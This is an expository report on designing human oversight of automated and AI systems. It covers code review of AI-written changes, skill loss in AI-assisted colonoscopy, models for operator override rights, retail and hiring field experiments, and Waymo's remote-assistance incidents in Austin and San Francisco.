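The company saw no sudden fall in quality. The share of changes that developers later reversed declined slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change was merged, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix to the same repository than a new feature. The researchers caution that these measures can miss defects, outages and code that is hard to maintain. People may have been reviewing many changes that did not need it, or problems may not have appeared yet.

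*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI projects and found that human review generally declined as signs of AI automation increased. Changes written with AI received less review than others, but weighting the results by contributor removed that gap. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a survey of 2,590 people, found no support for the idea that AI review tools remove the difficulty of reviewing a large number of changes. Interviews suggested that people often adopted the tools because they already had too much to review.

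Software teams can run automatic tests and reverse a bad change, often within minutes. A hospital can't reverse a missed diagnosis in the same way, so it has less reason to accept reduced human review just because nothing has gone wrong yet. In either setting, managers should decide which cases can go without human review before reviewers have more cases than they can check and must choose which to skip.

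### Skill loss and the colonoscopy study

Checking also requires skills that people may lose when a system does the work. Bainbridge expected this loss in process plants. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for it among experienced doctors at four Polish centres. At the end of 2021, the centres introduced AI that helps doctors find polyps (growths in the bowel). Afterwards, doctors performed some colonoscopies with the AI and some without.

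The researchers compared only the colonoscopies performed without AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a type of polyp that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months afterwards. That is six fewer patients in every hundred, with a plausible range of about two to ten.

The study was observational, so it cannot establish that AI caused the fall. The two periods involved different patients, and although the study adjusted for age and sex, other differences may have remained. It had no comparison group of centres that carried on without AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have affected the result. Workload is an obvious candidate, because the total number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, and busier doctors may have examined each patient less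 thoroughly.

Even if AI was the cause, the doctors may have kept their skill but got used to waiting for the software to mark polyps, and so searched less actively when it was off. That habit would probably be easier to correct than a lost ability to recognise them. A trial could separate the explanations by assigning some centres to use AI and others to wait, and having doctors at all of them search the same recorded colonoscopies before and after the first group starts using it. Poor results on the recordings would suggest lost recognition, whereas a fall in detection only in real examinations would point to workload or effort.

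An analysis of 43 clinical trials, cited in Knowable Magazine's *AI won't replace radiologists but will change their jobs*, concluded that colonoscopies with AI reveal more polyps than conventional ones, so the finding is also not a reason to avoid AI in colonoscopy. The concern is what happens when the software is unavailable or wrong. A clinic that depends on its doctors in those cases should measure how well they work without the software, starting before it is introduced.

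### Ways to keep operators capable

Practice without automation, which Bainbridge recommended, is the most direct remedy. The Straits Times notes that airlines encourage pilots to fly by hand occasionally for the same reason, but the column cites no study that measures the benefit. But the Polish doctors still performed nearly half their colonoscopies without AI after it arrived, so if they did lose skill, that much ordinary practice did not prevent it. Practice may work better with feedback, for example if a colleague or the software reviews the recording afterwards and shows the doctor what they missed.

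Rotation moves people between watching a system and doing other work. The laboratory studies of visual monitoring that Bainbridge cited support short turns at a screen where little happens, but they do not show that rotation preserves the skill to judge a difficult case. That skill depends on what people do in the rest of the rotation. Each change of operator also adds a handover, so frequent rotation suits jobs in which the next person can understand the situation quickly.

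Simulation lets operators rehearse faults that are too rare or dangerous to practise on real equipment. The NTSB cites research that emergencies demand extra effort partly because pilots rarely get to practise the skills needed. This supports rehearsal but does not show how much training is enough or how long its effects last. Boeing's tests show that a simulator can leave out the hardest part of a fault. An office can rehearse on a smaller scale by giving clerks old cases with known errors, including some in which the program's explanation sounds convincing.

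Reducing alarms helps with attention and time, though not directly with skill. Müller and colleagues review evidence that too much information makes decisions slower and worse, especially under time pressure. The NTSB adds that competing alerts can narrow a pilot's attention and delay the response. Grouping alarms that come from the same fault and showing the likely cause at the top is better than switching alarms off, which could remove one that operators need. The 737 MAX crews, for example, needed an additional alert warning that their sensors disagreed, and some indication of which action to take first.

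If each alarm takes 30 seconds to deal with, 50 alarms an hour take up 25 minutes. Cutting them to 20 an hour would free 15 minutes, enough for two more of the six-minute checks.

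## Deciding when operators may override the system

Operators with good information and enough time can still make a decision worse by changing it. An organisation therefore has to decide which overrides to allow, and it has more options than yes or no:

- free override, where the operator may replace any decision with any other
- override within limits, where the operator may change a decision only by a set amount, or change only a set number of decisions
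- override in one direction, such as raising a risk score but not lowering it
- override with a second person's consent
- emergency stop, where the operator may halt the system but not decide in its place
- no override

One job may need several levels of authority. A mine controller might set truck speeds freely below a limit, need a colleague's consent to release a new road, and have no authority to override the automatic brakes.

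### Speed, reversibility and harm

Some options are impractical when the consequences of a decision follow quickly. Requiring consent, for example, only makes sense when the decision can wait for it. Very fast faults need automatic protection, as Bainbridge argued. With ten or twenty seconds, an operator may manage to press a stop button but probably cannot work out a better setting or find a supervisor.

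An emergency stop also requires that the system be safe once it has stopped. A haul truck can stand on the road with its brakes on, but an aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, and halting a chemical reaction halfway may be more dangerous than finishing it. Where stopping is unsafe, operators need a fallback they can switch to and enough practice to run it.

Letting operators override the system freely is easiest to defend where mistakes are small and easy to undo, as when a shop manager sets a bad price and can change it the next day. If a pharmacist releases a contaminated batch of medicine, the doses that patients have already taken cannot be recovered, so a second opinion is worth the delay.

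But the second person has to look at the individual case. At the online fashion retailer Zalando, an algorithm sets most prices, category managers propose changes, and pricing managers approve the changes for each country. The pricing managers approve changes in batches that can contain thousands of products, according to Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*. They check only whether the overall level of discount suits the country's business plans. This helps control the total discount but would not catch a single mistaken price.

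Letting operators override the system in only one direction suits decisions where one kind of mistake is much worse than the other, as with the Spanish police's risk scores. But the designer has to know which direction is safer. Slowing down is usually safer for a truck on a wet ramp, but not for a car joining a motorway.

Capping the size of each change prevents operators from making large mistakes, but it also prevents them from correcting large mistakes by the system. An operator who may adjust a furnace by only two degrees can do little if a faulty sensor puts it 40 degrees out. A capped override should therefore come with a stop control or a quick way to reach someone with more authority. Capping the number of changes encourages operators to save them for the cases they are surest about, but they could run out early on a day when the system performs badly.

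Removing the override makes sense for protection systems that act very fast, and for decisions where the operator knows nothing that the system does not. Someone still has to limit what the system can do. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) mentions automatic pricing that listed a textbook at $23 million, and a mistake that priced thousands of products at a penny and cost many small sellers up to £100,000. Maximum and minimum prices would have prevented these failures without anyone watching the system.

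### When a correction adds more error than it removes

Operators' private information is the usual reason for letting them override a system. A simple model shows why having it is not enough.

Suppose a system forecasts how many units of a product a shop will sell. Its errors average zero and have a variance of 100, which means that a typical error is about 10 units. Of that variance, 16 comes from facts only the operator knows, such as a road closure outside the shop. The other 84 comes from things neither of them knows. The operator corrects every forecast for the private facts but misjudges their effect, which adds some random noise:

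variance after correction = 100 − 16 + variance of the operator's noise

If the noise has a variance of 9, the total falls to 93. If it has a variance of 36, the total rises to 120, even though this operator knows the same facts. A full correction helps only if the noise variance is below 16, because otherwise the operator adds at least as much error as they remove.

The organisation does not have to choose between accepting a correction and ignoring it. It can apply part of each correction, using a weight w between 0 and 1. For the noisier operator, the result is:

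variance = 84 + 16(1 − w)² + 36w²

The variance is lowest, at about 95, when w = 16/(16 + 36), or about 0.31. So when the operator wants to add 10 units to a forecast, the organisation should add about three.

| | Noise variance 9 | Noise variance 36 |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 100 | 100 |
| Full correction | 93 | 120 |
| Best weight | 0.64 | 0.31 |
| Variance with the best weight | 90 | 95 |

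Even the better operator's corrections work best when the organisation applies only a fraction of each one. It can estimate that fraction from past cases by plotting the error in each forecast against the correction the operator proposed. Under the model's assumptions, the slope of the best-fitting line is the best fraction to apply. This works for a sales forecast, provided that the correction does not itself change the sales.

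The calculation assumes that the operator's noise averages zero and that the noise, the error due to private facts and the remaining error are all independent of one another. The result depends heavily on the noise being independent. Suppose the better operator and the system both rely on the same outdated stock count, so the operator's noise tends to push the forecast further in the wrong direction. If the correlation between the noise and the system's remaining error is 0.5, the full correction gives a variance of about 120 instead of 93.

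The operator in this model also corrects every case. Suppose instead that the private facts matter in only 4% of cases, where they move sales by 20 units up or down. They still account for a variance of 16 (4% of 20²). If the noisier operator recognises those cases and adjusts only them, the variance falls to 84 + 0.04 × 36, or about 85, which is lower than the steadier operator achieves by adjusting everything. An organisation can therefore gain more by finding out when its operators have something to add than by making all their corrections a little more accurate.

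### Retailers that ignored some of their staff's overrides

The most direct way to measure the value of overrides is to let staff propose them, then ignore some at random. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override*, did this at a US car parts retailer. An algorithm used local car registrations, weather and sales histories to flag underperforming products for removal from individual shops. The retailer's buyers could override it by keeping a flagged product, and their override rate was 71%, according to Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022) in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*.

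George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* describes the trial, which lasted 12 months and covered more than 30,000 products. The retailer followed the buyers' overrides in some shops and ignored them in a random selection of others. The overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall, but increased it by more than 23% for products that were new to the market and still in their growth stage. The overall result was negative because most of the products were mature or in decline, and the algorithm did better on those.

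The researchers' explanation is that a new part has no sales history for the algorithm to use. While cars are under warranty, dealers handle the repairs and order parts from the manufacturers, who therefore see early signs of demand and mention them to buyers. Interviews confirmed that such conversations were common, but the trial did not test whether they caused the better decisions. Letting buyers overrule the algorithm only on new products should work better than allowing or ignoring all overrides, but the retailer would need another trial to be sure.

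Zalando ran two shorter but larger experiments. Its algorithm sets a discount of up to 70% for each product in each country. Category managers, who follow fashion trends closely, overrode about 7% of daily prices. They could only lower a price further, and they applied the same discount in every country.

The first experiment lasted 15 days and covered about 33,000 products in 12 countries. To limit the commercial risk, the researchers ranked the overrides by the predicted difference in profit margin between the algorithm's price and the manager's, and included only the half they expected to perform worst. They then blocked the overrides for randomly chosen groups of similar products, without telling the category managers about the experiment.

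The second experiment lasted 13 days and covered about 650,000 products in eight countries. This time the researchers blocked every override in the treatment group, whatever its predicted quality. The table shows how blocking affected the products that managers had tried to reprice.

| Overrides blocked | Sales | Revenue | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, worst-ranked half | −65% | −60% | +237% |
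| Second experiment, all | −39% | −38% | −13%, not statistically significant |
| Second experiment, worse-ranked half | −27% | −21% | +11%, not statistically significant |
| Second experiment, better-ranked half | −50% | −51% | −32% |

The managers' better-ranked overrides were clearly valuable. Blocking them reduced profit on those products by about a third, with a plausible range of 11% to 54%. The worse-ranked overrides lost money in the first experiment, but the second could not confirm this. The 237% gain also overstates the improvement, because some of these products were losing money under the managers' discounts, which made the starting profit small.

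Two weeks is a short time to judge a discount because, as Huelden and colleagues note, managers often cut prices when they expect to be left with too much stock. Blocking the discount may raise profit now but leave the company with unsold coats in spring. Three of the four researchers worked at Zalando, which gave them unusual access but means the company was largely evaluating itself.

Still, the experiments suggest a practical alternative to a blanket rule, which is to rank proposed overrides and block the worst or send them for review. At Zalando the ranking used forecasts the company already had. The researchers think the ranking worked because the algorithm has its own restrictions, such as a maximum weekly price change. A manager may have good reason to go beyond those restrictions, and the forecast can then support the manager's price.

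This method would be dangerous as a safety filter because it favours overrides that agree with the system's own forecast, and an operator most needs to intervene when that forecast is wrong. With the stuck tank sensor, the system would rate an operator's decision to close the valve as a mistake, based on its forecast. A filter in a plant would need independent measurements, and it should never delay a stop.

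### Managers who hired against a test

Hiring decisions take longer to undo than pricing decisions, and the evidence about overriding them is less direct. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) studied 15 firms that recruited for simple service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The firms introduced an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red. Managers saw the ratings but could hire whomever they preferred.

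Introducing the test lengthened new staff's stay by about 25%. This mattered to the firms because they gave workers several weeks of paid training, and half left within about three months. The researchers counted exceptions, such as hiring a yellow applicant while a green one went unhired. They divided each count by the largest number of exceptions possible with those applicants and vacancies, so that managers with few green applicants would not appear to override the test unusually often.

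Managers whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher hired people who stayed 6–7% less time. If the exceptions had reflected good private information, their hires should have stayed longer. The researchers also looked at applicants whom a manager passed over and then hired in a later month. Green applicants passed over in favour of red ones stayed about 14% longer than the red ones. For green applicants passed over in favour of yellow ones, the difference was only about 4% and could easily have been due to chance.

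The firms did not assign discretion to managers at random, so this is weaker evidence than the retail trials. The data also did not include job offers. If a green applicant declined a job and the manager then hired a yellow one, this counted as an exception even though the manager had followed the test. The result held after the researchers made several adjustments for this. They also checked whether managers were choosing workers who would leave sooner but produce more, and found no sign of it in the quarter of workers whose hourly output they could measure.

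The study compared managers who made more exceptions with those who made fewer, so it cannot show that the best number is zero. Hoffman and colleagues suggest limiting exceptions, particularly for managers who make many, but warn that this could demoralise staff and prevent those with useful knowledge from using it. They also expect private judgement to be worth more in complex jobs. The human resources managers in the study generally did not supervise the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn from their hiring mistakes.

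### Advisers who decide what to do about an alert

Some algorithms only raise an alert, and a person decides how to respond. In *Discretion in the Loop*, Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025) studied such a system at Georgia State University, where software flagged students at risk and advisers decided how to help. The university had randomly assigned 520 students to an intensive advising programme and 517 to ordinary advising. After four years, the students in the intensive programme had higher grades and had completed more courses. Ten other institutions tried the programme without significant benefits.

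The researchers tested whether the advisers were using information that an algorithm would lack. The advisers had logged 5,269 meetings and chosen from a list of 20 kinds of help, such as correcting a timetable or suggesting career counselling. For each kind, the researchers checked whether the choice to offer it was related to the student's later results, after accounting for the data available to an algorithm. They found this relationship for five kinds, which made up about two-thirds of all the help given. The advisers' notes mentioned personal circumstances, money problems and career plans, which supports the idea that the advisers knew things missing from the records.

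Passing the test does not prove that the help worked. Suppose an adviser learns that a student cannot pay the rent and refers her to the finance office, but the student drops out anyway. The referral is related to the outcome because the adviser knew about the rent, even if the referral achieved nothing. Schechtman and colleagues say that passing their test is necessary but not sufficient to show expertise. The original trial randomised a whole programme of alerts, degree planning and advice, so it cannot separate the value of the advisers' discretion from the rest.

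The study is therefore good evidence that front-line staff have private information and use it. It is much weaker evidence about whether they should be able to override a system, because the software did not propose a response for them to reject.

### Letting people adjust a forecast slightly

Another argument for override rights is that people are more willing to use a system they can change. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey tested this in three experiments in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016). Participants predicted high-school students' percentile ranks on a maths test from nine facts about each student. They could use their own forecasts or those of a statistical model, and they earned more for accuracy. The researchers told them that the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

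In the first two experiments, with 288 and 816 participants, the researchers varied how much people could change the model's forecasts if they chose to use it.

| Changes allowed | Chose the model, first experiment | Chose the model, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 47% |
| Any change to 10 of the 20 forecasts | 73% | not tested |
| Up to 10 percentiles on each | 76% | 71% |
| Up to 5 percentiles on each | not tested | 71% |
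| Up to 2 percentiles on each | not tested | 68% |

People found a very small amount of control nearly as attractive as a larger amount. Those who could adjust the model also made more accurate forecasts on average, but this was because more of them used it instead of relying on their own guesses.

The third experiment separates the two effects. In the first round, the researchers randomly assigned 818 people to a method. Those who had to accept the model's forecasts made smaller errors than those who could change them freely, and did about as well as those who could change them by at most 10 percentiles. In the second round, people chose their own method. The average error was 17.9 percentiles for limited adjustment, 18.2 for the model alone, 20.3 for free adjustment and 24.5 for people's own forecasts. The difference between the first two figures is too small to show that limited adjustment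 improved the model's forecasts.

These results are useful to an employer whose staff can refuse to use a system at all. Slightly worse forecasts may be worth accepting if people then use them. The argument is weaker in a plant or warehouse where the system acts by default, because the staff already rely on it. Being able to adjust the system's output may still make the job more satisfying, as it did for the participants in the third experiment.

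The participants had no information that the model lacked, because it used the same nine facts. Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge that larger adjustments may improve accuracy when forecasters know something important that the algorithm does not. They did not test professional forecasters. Operators who can make only small adjustments should not be described as having decision authority, because they cannot correct a large error.

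An organisation can also reduce poor overrides by explaining what the system is designed to achieve. The fashion retailer Zara introduced software that recommended clearance prices. The software had raised revenue by almost 6% in a pilot, but managers often ignored its recommendations after the full launch in 2010. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca found that managers paid too much attention to how fast stock was selling, whereas the software was designed to maximise revenue. Adding the revenue measure to the screen had no significant effect. When Zara also added a reference point to help managers interpret the number, franchise managers, who could still override the software, followed its recommendations 9.5 percentage points more often, from 46.4% before the change.

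### From retail profit to plant safety

The retail results fit a wider pattern. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, cite a review of 53 studies that compared people, algorithms and people assisted by algorithms. The assisted people did best in only 16. In McLaughlin and Spiess's own online hiring experiment, however, people given recommendations designed to influence them only where they were unsure did best, outperforming both unassisted people and the best algorithm alone.

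But most of this evidence concerns average results over many similar decisions, each with modest consequences. Letting plant operators override the system may lose money on average in ordinary use and still be worthwhile because of one rare event.

Suppose operators override a plant's control system 1,000 times a year and each override costs an average of $500 in lost production, for a total of $500,000 a year. Once every ten years, on average, an override prevents a $20 million accident, which saves an average of $2 million a year. The right to override is then worth a net $1.5 million a year. Yet a 12-month trial would have about a 90% chance of including no such override, and would then show only the loss. The trial in the car-parts shops could measure profit well because the shops made thousands of comparable decisions, but the same design would be poor for measuring how well overrides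 prevent disasters.

A year of costly stops doesn't show that the stop button is useless, and the same reasoning applies to harmful overrides. An operator may bypass a safety interlock for years to keep production going without having an accident, but that record doesn't show that the bypass is safe.

Designers can too easily defend any override by saying that it might prevent a disaster one day. They should name the fault the operator is meant to catch, the evidence the operator would see and the time available. Simulator sessions can then test this claim. The sessions should include false alarms as well as real faults, because otherwise an operator who stops the plant every time would get a perfect score.

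Plants also differ from shops because each decision in a continuous process changes the conditions for the next, whereas the variance model treats decisions separately. An operator who cools a reactor early may leave it in a state that the controller's plan did not allow for. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that in such sequences even rare departures from an algorithm's plan can produce much worse results than either following it throughout or keeping the old method. They also give examples where mixing the algorithm's plan with the old method does better than either alone. Before allowing overrides in the middle of a sequence, engineers should therefore check what the system does after an override and whether it can recover.

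Operators override some recommendations because the system lacks a fact it should have had. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet describe a study of Alibaba's warehouses, where software recommended a box size for each order. The software did not account for goods that fold or compress, so workers could sometimes use a smaller box. When researchers changed the recommendations for orders that workers were likely to repack, departures from the recommendations fell by 19.3% and packing time by 4.5%. If operators keep making the same good correction, it makes more sense to build it into the system than to rely on them to make it every time.

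### Choosing an override right

For each decision on the role map, the designer chooses separately whether operators may override the system. The designer can read the table below from the top and use the first row that fits. If the decision has a safe stopping state that an operator can reach in time, the operator should have an emergency stop as well.

Field experiments give some support to the two rows on reversible decisions where operators have private information. The other rows rest mainly on reasoning about time and harm, so they need testing in the workplace where they will be used. Any override right will do little good if operators expect a penalty for using it. If operators face strict limits on changing the system's outputs, they may be tempted to change the inputs instead.

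| Situation | Right to give the operator | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Harm comes faster than a person can respond | None | Automatic protection, tested by engineers who answer for it |
| The operator has only seconds, and stopping is safe | Emergency stop | A control within reach that needs no permission, and a separate decision to restart |
| The operator has only seconds, and stopping is unsafe | Switch to a prepared fallback | Regular practice with realistic faults |
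| There is time to think, and one kind of mistake is much worse | Free override towards the safer side | Someone who can approve a change in the other direction |
| There is time to wait, and a mistake either way is serious and hard to undo | Override with a second person's consent | A second person who examines the case using independent evidence, and a rule for when nobody replies |
| Mistakes are reversible, and the operator has no private information | None | Maximum and minimum outputs, and a way to report errors to someone who can correct them |
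| Mistakes are reversible, and the organisation can identify cases where operators know more | Free override in those cases | Regular comparison of overridden decisions with similar ones left alone |
| Mistakes are reversible, and operators have private information but their corrections are noisy | Override within limits | A limit based on past results, and quick access to someone who can correct a larger error |

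## Designing the work of supplying data to the system

An operator who cannot change a system's decisions may still determine many of them, because they depend on what the operator enters. Suppose a council's program grants home help to anyone who scores at least 50 points, and an applicant has 40 points from her age, income and medical record. The clerk then answers the question "Can this person wash without help?" A "no" adds 15 points, which qualifies her for help. The same answer would not change the decision for an applicant who already had 60 points.

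The clerk cannot override the program but influences its decisions through the answers entered. An analyst can measure this influence by rerunning past cases in a test copy of the system with one answer changed and counting how often the decision changes. Comparing only the program's result with the final decision would miss this influence, because the two always match. If changing the answer to one question reverses 30% of decisions and changing the answer to another reverses 0.1%, the first question usually deserves more training and checking. The second deserves as much attention, however, if one of those rare reversals could lead to a death.

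### Four kinds of data

| Kind of data | Example | What the operator judges | Common fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine reading | A tank level or a patient's temperature | When and how to measure | Copying the last value |
| Structured judgement | "Yes", "no" or "not known" for each item on VioGén's form | Which listed answer is closest | No answer fits |
| Answer to the system's question | Whether a row of cones closes a lane | What the scene shows, often within seconds | Answering from habit |
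| Correction of an input | Raising a sales forecast before software orders stock | Whether the system's figure is wrong, and by how much | Choosing a figure for its effect |

Each kind of data needs a different check. A second thermometer can confirm a temperature, but a judgement needs another person to examine the case. Nobody can check an answer about a road scene unless the system saves the pictures the operator saw. The organisation can check a corrected sales forecast against the actual sales once they are known.

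Forms and prompts also limit operators to what the designer thought to ask. Corrections are often the only way to enter a fact that no question covers, so if operators aren't allowed to make them, information that only the operators have can go unused even when they answer every question well.

### Asking for a forecast or an adjustment

When operators have information the system lacks, the wording of the question affects how much of it the system can use. Ibrahim, Kim and Tong (2021), in *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms*, compare two ways of asking. People can be asked for a direct forecast, such as how many loaves a shop will sell tomorrow, or for a "private information adjustment", which is how much the algorithm should change its forecast to allow for facts it does not use. Either answer becomes an input to the algorithm rather than a replacement for its forecast. Using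 simplified mathematical models, they prove that asking for the adjustment produces more accurate predictions when people make random errors.

For example, a bakery's algorithm might forecast sales of 100 loaves for an ordinary Saturday, while the manager knows about a street fair that should add 20 more.

| Question | Her estimate for an ordinary Saturday | Her allowance for the fair | Her answer | Effect of the fair, as the algorithm would infer it |
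|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjustment | Not needed | 20 | +20 | 20 |
| Direct forecast, if she guesses low | 90 | 20 | 110 | 10 |
| Direct forecast, if she guesses high | 112 | 20 | 132 | 32 |

The algorithm can subtract its estimate of 100 from her direct forecast to work out what she knows, but the difference also includes her error about ordinary Saturdays. In the variance model for overrides, this error would be extra noise. If she estimated ordinary Saturdays exactly as the algorithm does, both questions would give the same result.

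The adjustment question also has a weakness, because she has to know what the algorithm already uses. If the algorithm has a calendar of local events and has already raised its forecast to 120 for the fair, adding 20 counts the fair twice, whereas a direct forecast of 120 would not. The screen should therefore list, next to the question, the facts already in the forecast.

*Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* offers the related hypothesis that people average their own prediction with the algorithm's, and that the weight they give each stays the same whether or not they have private information. If the weights were equal, a manager who expects 120 loaves would change the algorithm's forecast of 100 to 110. She would make the same change on the day of the fair, when it is too small, and on a day when she has merely guessed high and should leave the forecast alone. Asking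 her to name the fact behind an adjustment, and accepting zero adjustment as an ordinary answer, should make this habit less likely.

Workers may also cooperate more with a system that uses their forecasts as inputs. Kawaguchi's *When Will Workers Follow an Algorithm?* describes a field experiment at a drinks vending-machine business, where workers were generally reluctant to follow an algorithm's advice on which products to stock. They became more willing when the algorithm took their forecasts into account. This result is a reason to ask workers for forecasts, but it does not show that the forecasts improved the advice.

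### Letting merchants change the forecast

Better evidence on that point comes from a large field experiment at a car-parts chain. In *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025) studied an algorithm that manages stock and takes sales forecasts as an input. They compared profits when merchants could change the forecasts with profits when the automation ran without human intervention. The merchants' changes raised profitability by 4.92% on average.

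In the earlier car-parts trial, by contrast, buyers who overrode the algorithm's output lowered profits overall. They were deciding whether to keep a product in a shop at all, rather than how much of it to stock, so the contrast doesn't establish that people should change inputs instead of outputs. A fair comparison would let some merchants change the forecast and others change the order quantity for the same products. One likely advantage of changing the input is that the algorithm still accounts for other factors, such as delivery times.

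The 4.92% is an average. The benefit varied with the product's profit margin, its stage in the product life cycle and the size of its supplier. Kesavan and colleagues interpret these differences in terms of the merchants' motivation, opportunity and ability. A company that copied the idea would need to find out which of its own products benefit.

The experiment also supports an older finding that better forecasts do not necessarily bring better profits. Suppose a shop loses $50 each time a customer wants a part that is out of stock, and $2 for each extra part it holds. A merchant who adds five units to an accurate forecast makes the forecast worse but may raise profit by preventing lost sales. Anyone who later uses the figure as an estimate of demand will overestimate demand by five units. The software should have one field for expected sales and another for the safety margin, so the merchant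 can get the extra stock without distorting the forecast.

### Remote assistance for driverless cars

A bad entry takes days to have an effect in a shop, but an entry about a road can affect a car within seconds, as it does for the people who assist the driverless taxis of Alphabet's Waymo. In February 2026, about 70 of these assistants were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). That is one assistant for roughly every 43 cars.

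When the driving software encounters something ambiguous, it sends a request to a free assistant with the right certification; the assistants do not watch particular cars. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) explains that the assistant sees live camera views and a 3D picture of what the car has detected, and can rewind the video. Most exchanges are questions and answers, for example about which lane a row of cones closes. In harder cases the assistant can propose a path or request a particular lane.

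The car controls its steering and braking throughout, and its software can reject the advice. In one of Waymo's examples, the car delayed taking a proposed path because a cyclist was about to enter it. Waymo told Senator Edward Markey in a February 2026 letter that an exchange typically lasts seconds, and that the software resolves the vast majority of requests before an assistant answers. The company also has a tool that can prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph, but says nobody has used it outside training.

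Waymo's assistants therefore supply data in nearly everything they do. Tesla's assistants have the same job title but can also drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report on seven companies by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey.

Assistants who only answer requests cannot warn a car about something its software has not detected. After a shooting in Austin, Texas, Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) pointed to the limits of this arrangement when a vehicle or the public needs urgent help.

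#### A wrong answer about a school bus

On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus that was picking up children on the other side of the road. The bus had its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. The car sent an assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally, and there was no crash. This account comes from NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), which is preliminary and does not yet give a probable cause.

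Whatever the cause turns out to be, a designer could fix some weaknesses in the exchange. The question combines two facts, so a "No" could mean that the vehicle was not a school bus or that its signals were off. The car had already stopped, which was safe, and one answer was enough to set it moving again. A wrong "No" put a moving car beside children, whereas a wrong "Yes" would have caused only a short delay.

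The software's right to reject bad advice did not help in Austin. All seven companies assured the senator that their software would ignore dangerous advice, but the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey argues that the Austin case casts doubt on this. Whether software can catch bad advice depends on the kind of advice. A car can check a proposed path against its own sensors, which is how one car detected the cyclist. In Austin, the car had much less to check the assistant's answer against, since uncertainty about the bus was the reason its software had requested help.

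The senator's report also questions whether the assistant had a US driving licence and whether slow communications played a part. Neither seems likely to be the main explanation. The assistant was in Michigan, and the Waymo staff who hold foreign licences are in the Philippines. Waymo gives a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds for its US centres, which would hardly matter for a stationary bus.

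One wrong answer is not enough to estimate how often assistants make mistakes. Every company refused to tell the senator how often its assistants intervene, and Waymo treats its incident records as confidential. Waymo (2025) reports an outside audit of its assistance programme. According to the company's letter, the audit examined training and daily practice and confirmed that the programme follows the industry's guidance. The letter does not state how often the assistants' answers are correct.

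The wrong answer also doesn't explain the other times Waymo cars have passed school buses. The company updated its software in late 2025 to fix the problem. The US road-safety regulator has since opened an inquiry into whether the fix worked, because most of the incidents happened after the update, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*.

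#### Too many questions during a power cut

Three weeks before the Austin incident, Waymo's assistants had the opposite problem and answered too late. On 20 December 2025, a power cut blacked out nearly a third of San Francisco, including many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but their software sometimes requests an assistant's confirmation that it is safe to go, and the car waits for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in requests created a backlog and delayed responses.

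Waymo (2026) reported to California's Public Utilities Commission that signals began to fail around noon without causing its cars much trouble. At about 5 pm requests rose well above normal, and at about 5:55 pm the company suspended its service. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars were in the affected area at some point and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Some of these stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, and over 96% of the 1,593 ended with the car driving on by itself. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, describes over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but Waymo's figure is for stops, and one car could make several.

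The city's account, *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), identifies 42 reported incidents with driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold. A disabled Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes.

A small shortage of assistants can cause long waits. Suppose ten assistants each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they handle 20 a minute. If 25 arrive each minute, the queue grows by five a minute. After 55 minutes, 275 requests are waiting, and a new one takes about 14 minutes to reach an assistant. In practice the queue would grow more slowly because a waiting car sends no new requests, but that car may be stopped in a junction.

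Staffing for an average day leaves too few operators when one event causes many cars to send the same request at once. Waymo says it set cautious rules for confirmation requests during early deployment and is now changing them to suit a larger fleet. It has added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic signals, and a way to mark a region as blacked out so that cars send fewer requests.

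Answering once for a whole region is much more efficient, but a mistake then affects every car there. The designer needs to decide who removes the outage mark when the power returns, and what a car should do if a signal inside the region is working. Regional information also may not be enough to clear a jam. Stanford CIS, the Center for Internet and Society at Stanford Law School, observed that some robotaxis were blocking others that day, so someone might have to free them in a particular order, which is difficult if assistants deal with each car separately.

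### How input data go bad

Operators can answer every prompt on time and still supply poor data. If 99 confirmation requests in 100 should get the answer "proceed", an assistant who always clicks "proceed" will be right 99% of the time and faster than a colleague who checks each request. Waymo measures its assistants by correctness and handling time, and a simple average of either could reward this habit. There is no evidence that the habit played a part in Austin. Calculating accuracy separately for each correct answer would reveal it, because this assistant would score 100% on "proceed" and 0% on "wait".

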